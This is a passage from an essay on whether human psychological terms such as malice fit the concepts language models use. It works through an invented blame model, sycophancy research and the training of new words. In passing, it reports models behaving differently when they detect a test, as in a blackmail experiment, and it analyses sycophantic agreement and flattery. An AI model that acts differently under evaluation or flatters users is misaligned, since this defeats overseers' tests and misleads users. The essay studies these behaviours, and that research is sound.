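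Camp also says that calling someone confused evaluates their reasoning and does not describe their mind. MacFarlane disagrees, and compares Fred's mind to a filing system in which one folder receives information from two sources. MacFarlane's account suits language models better, because researchers can look inside a model for something that works like that folder.

Hartry Field's treatment of scientific terms in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) is less drastic than Camp's. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, "mass" in Newton's physics refers partially to two quantities that relativity separates, proper mass and relativistic mass. If a sentence counts as true when it is true of both quantities, many of Newton's claims about mass can still be true. By the same rule, the merged model is right about the successful attack, neither right nor wrong about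 the careful roofer, and wrong about the pair.

On a different approach, the concept means "malice or harm", so the model classifies both roofers correctly. Landrum (2022), in *Coordination, Content, and Conflation*, discusses the difficulty this raises, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a cow. We would call this a mistake, but we could also say that the person has correctly recognised a "cow-or-horse". If we always allow that second description, nobody can ever misidentify anything. Landrum answers that what many concepts are about depends on how the person first acquired them.

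The accounts give different verdicts on the model.

| Account | Successful attack | Careful roofer | Careful roofer and failed saboteur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truth value (Camp) | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Truth from a perspective (MacFarlane) | True from both | True as harm, false as malice | False from both |
| Partial reference (Field) | True | Neither true nor false | False |
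| "Either" | True | True | True |

In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) treats a concept as an ability to recognise the same thing on different occasions. On her account, what a concept is about depends on its purpose, which is what it was selected for. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, explain that this allows for equivocal concepts, where there is no fact about which of two things the concept refers to. Millikan's theory covers people, materials and natural kinds, so applying it to malice goes beyond what she proposes.

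Still, it suggests looking at why training produced the merged quantity. If the quantity improved predictions only because it tracked malice, and it tracked harm as a by-product, then the concept is about malice and the model is wrong about the careful roofer. If tracking malice and tracking harm both improved predictions, the concept is equivocal, and the fault lies in the concept rather than in any single judgment. Researchers could investigate this by training models on text in which only malice, or only harm, affects what comes next, and checking whether the same quantity develops.

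These accounts also differ over whether a confused person has a false belief. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, considers identical twins, Bill and Biff, who have convinced an acquaintance that they are one man called Phil. Camp and Millikan argue that the acquaintance can't believe that Bill is Biff, because he has no separate thought of either twin. Unnsteinsson thinks the acquaintance can believe it implicitly, and that we can describe the mistake in our own terms, which do separate the twins.

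Merging affects how a model can be corrected. If a model has separate concepts of injury and intention but falsely believes that injuries are always deliberate, a sentence in the prompt could contradict that belief. A model that has merged the two concepts has no separate judgment of intention for that sentence to change.

For the invented model, "either" is the best description of what $m$ responds to, and the test of causal abstraction supports it. But if someone asks whether the careful roofer meant to hurt her colleague and the model answers "Yes", the answer is still false, because "meant to" has an established meaning in English that doesn't depend on the model's concepts. The engineer's explanation is false for a different reason, which is that the model made no judgment about the roofer's intention.

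### Is merging harmless if the two always go together?

One could reply that none of this matters if malice and harm always occur together. The explanation would then always name a property that was present, and would never predict a wrong verdict. The history of physics offers some support. Relativistic mass exceeds proper mass by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $v$ is an object's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the difference is about five parts in a billion, so astronomers could use Newton's single concept for two centuries with almost no error. At 90% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 2.3 times proper mass, and anyone who designs a particle accelerator has to know which one an equation refers to.

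The reply is therefore right as long as the unusual cases never arise. Geiger and colleagues make a similar concession in their 2025 paper. If we only wanted to explain one fixed set of behaviour, we could hardly ask for more than a description that gets all of its causes and effects right. But we almost always want to use a small sample of what a system does to work out what it will do elsewhere, including after further training.

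Their example is a child who can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. We might explain this by saying that she recognises sameness. If she then fails when arrows replace the faces, we should conclude that she recognises, at best, sameness within a limited range of objects. Similarly, if the engineer has tested only attacks and ordinary days, the results could support at most the claim that the model detects malice when harm accompanies it, and they support equally well the claim that it detects harm when malice accompanies it.

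More tests of the same sort would not help. The engineer's original explanation was that only the intention matters and that a malicious act gets 80 points. If the engineer patches $m$ between attacks and ordinary days, this explanation predicts every result correctly. If the stories come from text in which malice and harm agree 95% of the time, it still correctly predicts the results of 95% of patches, and an engineer could easily mistake the other 5% for noise.

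People are also more likely to ask for advice about unusual cases. With the same 95% agreement, 1,000 incidents and ordinary days on building sites would include 475 successful attacks, 25 failed attempts and 25 accidents. Suppose a company consults the model about 10% of the successful attacks, because most are clear, and about 80% of the failed attempts and accidents. Those unusual cases are 5% of what happens on the sites but 46% of the cases the company asks about. An explanation that is nearly always right about ordinary text would then be wrong, or right by luck, in almost half of the cases where someone relies on it.

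Merging also makes the effects of further training harder to predict. Suppose the developers decide that the model is too hard on accidents, and train it until an accident gets 10 points of blame instead of 40. A model with two concepts could give less weight to harm and still assign 40 points to a failed attempt and 50 to a successful attack. If the merged model changes only how much blame each unit of $m$ adds, it will assign 10 points to the failed attempt and 20 to the successful attack, and will no longer condemn anyone. The training might instead teach the model to separate the two concepts, but the developers can't assume this. If they believed the engineer's explanation, they would expect the model to remain severe with saboteurs, and they wouldn't discover their mistake by testing it only on accidents.

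## Should human psychological terms be kept, revised or replaced?

If the label "malice" has failed on accidents, an engineer could keep the word and accept some errors, study the model's behaviour and leave its internals for later, change what the category covers, or invent a new word for whatever the model tracks. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended each option.

### Treating a model as a rational agent

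The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A player could work it out from the machine's physics, from its program, or by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance, and it is usually the only practical one during a game. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour.

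Language models now do a lot that is natural to explain by what they believe and want. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that coding agents break a goal into smaller ones, run tests and try again when a plan fails. They also find strong evidence that models represent the world internally. But they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, mainly because a small change to a prompt can change what a model does. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different answers.

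When a model merges concepts, the intentional stance can give wrong predictions in unusual cases. The invented model assigns 40 points of blame for malice and 40 for harm. Someone who treats it as a reasonable judge would expect it to excuse the careful roofer, but it gives her 40 points. They could reply that the model must believe she meant harm, but then it should give her 80, as it would an attacker. The essay *grokking the intentional stance* argues more generally that the stance isn't enough to predict behaviour in new situations, because we also need assumptions about how the system works.

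### Looking for beliefs and goals inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to find attitudes such as belief and desire in a model's internals. These are attitudes to propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" would be active whether a model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, since a model that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that aims to cause an earthquake.

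The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. Current tools provide only parts of this record. Sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than at showing how concepts combine into a claim. A model's written reasoning comes in full sentences, but it often misdescribes what happened inside the model.

A thought log could still record a merged concept. For the careful roofer, the entry "judges that she meant harm" would be false, but "judges that she meant harm or caused it" would be a fair description. Both entries report an attitude to a proposition, so merging is a problem for the first entry but not for the log's format. Chalmers also expects that researchers will have to refine "belief" and "desire", and he allows attitudes in a generalised sense that even a thermostat can have, so his position partly revises human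 terms.

But even an accurate log may not show whether a model has merged malice and harm into one concept or evaluates them separately and then combines the results. The engineer needs to know which, because the two kinds of model might respond quite differently to further training.

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile. Researchers usually start with a checklist. For a belief, they might ask whether an internal state is generally accurate, fits with the model's other states, occurs across many subjects and guides what the model does.

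But other attitudes can also meet many of the criteria on this checklist. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Acceptance guides action, as belief does, but it depends on practical stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence, which they don't do when they train a probe on a list of true and false sentences.

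Intentions raise a similar problem. In one experiment, a model writing a rhyming couplet had settled on a final word, but an alternative rhyme still influenced the line. The philosopher who analysed the result took this as a sign that the model had not committed itself in the way an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan in mind while carrying out their first.

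They propose starting with what models do in varied conversations, changing the instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier context. They cite research on weakly electric fish as a precedent. Scientists had studied the fish's response to electrical signals that covered the whole body, and they realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much more local signals. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

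With this approach, researchers can answer practical questions without deciding whether models have beliefs. In one study that Friedman and Duede describe, researchers asked models about issues such as a ban on single-use plastics and checked whether they chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models read about or debated an issue, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

This is sound advice for a suspected merger. An engineer who wants to know how a model treats accidents can test it on accidents. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Accidents are a severe test of "the model condemns malice" because they involve harm without malice. Attacks and ordinary days are not, because harm and malice are either both present or both absent.

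But behavioural measures can also mix up linked properties. Friedman and Duede cite evidence that models' made-up answers read more like stories than their accurate ones, and suggest checking unusually story-like answers more closely. Such a check would flag a true anecdote but miss a dry, false statistic. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Claude did in the blackmail experiment. Friedman and Duede think behaviour should guide both interpretability and the attribution of attitudes to models, and they reject neither.

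### How neuroscience revised its categories

Brain researchers have argued for two decades about their cognitive ontology, the list of mental processes their field recognises. Many had hoped to match each process with its own brain region, but the evidence didn't support this. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston discussed an area on the underside of the left hemisphere that some researchers had named for its response to written words. The area also responds when people name pictures or read Braille by touch. Price and Friston proposed describing it more broadly, as linking sensory information to actions.

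Researchers often saw activity in Broca's area, which is known for its role in speech, and inferred that the person was processing language. In 2006, Russell Poldrack used a database of imaging results to calculate that such activity should raise the probability of language processing from 50% to only about 69%, because the area is active in many other tasks.

One response is to decide which categories to keep by looking at the mechanisms behind them. The philosopher Carl Craver discusses two rules for this. A category should be split if different mechanisms explain different cases of it, and two categories should be merged if the same mechanism explains both. Memory is the standard example of splitting. After brain surgery, Henry Molaison could no longer form new memories of events, but he got better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember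 practising. Craver objects that people have to decide when two mechanisms count as the same, and their decision depends partly on what they want to explain.

Liga and colleagues found that the same attention heads produce verdicts on cruelty and rudeness. Steele and colleagues found that models store a cup's colour in the same place whether it is the real colour or the colour someone believes it to be. If a shared component were enough reason to treat two categories as one, we would have to treat belief and reality as one, even in models that answer questions about both correctly. It is safer to treat two categories as one only if no part of the model uses the difference between them.

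### One word for several behaviours

"Sycophancy" is a good test case for the splitting rule, because people use the word both for agreeing too readily and for flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model agrees with a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a user's true claim. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. The human word covers the first and third behaviours, and the second is a comparison.

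The researchers used nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions, keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average hidden state for all other examples from the average for examples of that behaviour. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07), then moved somewhat closer again. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2.

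They then steered three models along each direction. In each cell, the first number is the average change in the target behaviour, in percentage points, and the second is the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
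| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This is good evidence that agreement and praise are separate. The evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement are separate is weaker than it looks. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement therefore couldn't rise when the researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement, and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall when they steered away from genuine agreement. A single direction for agreement could have produced both results.

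The angles also have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model represents agreement along $v_1$ and the truth of the user's claim along $v_2$, with the two perpendicular, and that all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common. The method then gives directions proportional to $v_1 - v_2$ for sycophantic agreement and $v_1 + v_2$ for genuine agreement, so

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert v_1\rVert^2 - \lVert v_2\rVert^2}{\lVert v_1\rVert^2 + \lVert v_2\rVert^2}.$$

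If early layers don't yet represent whether the claim is true, $v_2$ is zero and the cosine is 1. If later layers represent truth as strongly as agreement, the cosine is 0. So the drop from 0.99 to 0.07 is what we would expect from a model with one concept of agreement and one of truth.

Harder tests left more room for differences between the agreement results. On questions about common misconceptions, the Qwen model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2% before steering. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours, while the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. In longer conversations where a user kept repeating a false assumption, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar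 effects on how often the model reversed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals).

A model can become more willing to endorse false claims without becoming equally willing to endorse true ones. The concepts of agreement and truth would together still explain this. An engineer could replace "sycophancy" with "agrees with claims it represents as false" or "flatters the user", which requires no new vocabulary. The wording should also make clear that these phrases describe conduct, because a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, as Chalmers notes about a "sycophancy" feature in Claude.

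### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that ordinary words will often be misleading. People like to find human concepts in machines, so a researcher who finds a neuron that tracks positive and negative reviews will call it a "sentiment neuron" and stop asking how it differs from sentiment. A new word would be a reminder that the two probably differ. It should be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative, and people should be able to combine it with other words.

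To teach a model such a word, they add it to the vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If $E_w$ is the vector for the new word $w$, training solves

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt that contains the word, $y_c$ is a response that fits its intended meaning, and $y_r$ is one that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model prefers $y_c$. Prompts without the word produce exactly the same behaviour as before.

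One of their words was meant to make a model's answers more varied. When Google's Gemma model was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. After 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed the right number, while random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

Another word was meant to convey a concept in the opposite direction, from the machine to people. The researchers trained it on the responses that Gemma had scored highest, so that it stood for what Gemma rates as a good answer. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Its refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The effect on scores was modest, with "extremely good" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

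Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple ideas, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence replies. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36%. They also asked Gemma what each word meant and had another model condense the replies into an instruction. Using that instruction in place of the word closed 83% of the gap.

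Some of Gemma's explanations would have been useless to a person. It gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence replies. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

A new word may add little when an idea already has an English name. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained new words to make a Mistral model give short or child-friendly answers, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Plain instructions worked about as well as the new word for short answers (each closed 95% of the gap) and better for child-friendly ones (86%, against 69% for the new word). When a prompt used both new words, the child-friendly figure fell to 23%.

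The method looks more useful for ideas that are hard to describe. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to the usual answer. Using the word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for putting examples in the prompt instead. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word on texts about a concept rather than on examples of behaviour. In one experiment, the text was the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower with the new word in place of the name.

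Teaching a model a new word cannot show that it has merged two concepts. A model that keeps malice and harm separate can still learn a word for "malice or harm" from training examples that favour stories with either over stories with neither, because the new word's vector can draw on both concepts. An engineer therefore has to establish the merger by other means before naming it.

### Could a person learn the word?

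People can learn concepts from machines. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe how researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Learning a merged concept doesn't mean giving up the distinction it ignores. Historians, for example, have learned what the Florentine Experimenters meant by "degree of heat" and still distinguish heat from temperature.

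Suppose the engineer calls the invented model's quantity "brell", so that an attack has a brell of 2 and an accident a brell of 1. A colleague could learn the word by reading scenes of all four kinds with their values, and then estimate the brell of new scenes.

Whether this check works depends on which new scenes are chosen. A colleague who has wrongly concluded that "brell" means malice will answer 2 whenever someone meant harm and 0 otherwise. Those answers will mostly be right in ordinary text, where malice and harm usually go together, but only half will be right in a balanced set of all four kinds of scene. Testing the word on another model isn't enough. As the example of "lack" shows, a word can work well between models even when people have no idea what it means.

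A second group could receive the phrase "malice plus harm" instead of the new word. If they did just as well, the word would only be more convenient. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description can often replace a new word, but argue that a short word is easier to build on, as "house" is in "courthouse". If the model really merges the two concepts, a new word might have another advantage, because the weight the model gives to malice and to harm could shift with the story's wording in ways that no short phrase captures.

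### Is there always something to name?

All these proposals are easiest to carry out if a model's behaviour divides into nameable parts. The most ambitious version of this idea in interpretability is the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a model computes passes through features, which are directions with meanings people can understand, so a complete list of features would describe the whole model.

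Researchers have found many meaningful directions in models, but that doesn't show that everything in a model corresponds to one. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the text the program reads or writes. A chess program that chooses a move after searching thousands of continuations contains a record of its decision, but it may not represent the reason in any single place. Dennett described a chess program whose designer remarked that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description usefully predicted how the program played, although nothing in the program stated that rule.

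Blame could work like this in a language model. Hundreds of small effects, from words such as "loosened", "wrist" and "sorry", might add up to a verdict without any internal quantity for malice, for harm or for the two combined. There might then be no good answer to whether the model has one concept or two. The engineer could still compare the model's verdicts on failed attempts and accidents, and "the model blames people for both" would still describe its behaviour accurately.

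### Predicting one answer

Suppose the engineer must predict, before the invented model reads the careful roofer's story, how much blame it will assign her. The correct answer is 40. The table compares the approaches when the engineer has studied only attacks and ordinary days, and when they have also studied failed attempts and other accidents.

| Approach | Attacks and ordinary days only | All four kinds of story |
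|---|---|---|
| Keep human terms | 0, because she meant no harm | 40, if the engineer adds that the model also penalises harm |
| Rely on behaviour | No clear prediction | 40, as for other accidents |
| Revise the terms | 0, because nothing yet suggests a revision | 40, from "malice plus harm" |
| Use a new word | Anything from 0 to 80, depending on what the engineer took it to mean | 40 |

In this simple case, the stories matter more than the vocabulary. The approaches differ more if developers then train the model to judge accidents more leniently. An engineer who relies on behaviour has to test the failed attempts again, but one who has established that a single quantity, whatever its name, produces the verdicts on both accidents and failed attempts has reason to expect more leniency towards failed attempts too.

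Vocabulary may still affect which stories people think of testing. "Malice" suggests that outcomes don't matter, so an engineer who uses the word has little reason to try an accident, whereas one who uses "brell" has reason to ask what raises it. Researchers could measure this effect by giving two groups of engineers the same results from stories about attacks and ordinary days, labelling the quantity "malice" for one group and "brell" for the other, and asking each engineer to choose ten more stories to test. If the second group chose more accidents and failed attempts, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would be right that an unfamiliar name keeps people from relying on their own assumptions. If both groups chose the same stories, the engineers could keep the familiar word but would need a rule requiring them to test the unusual cases.
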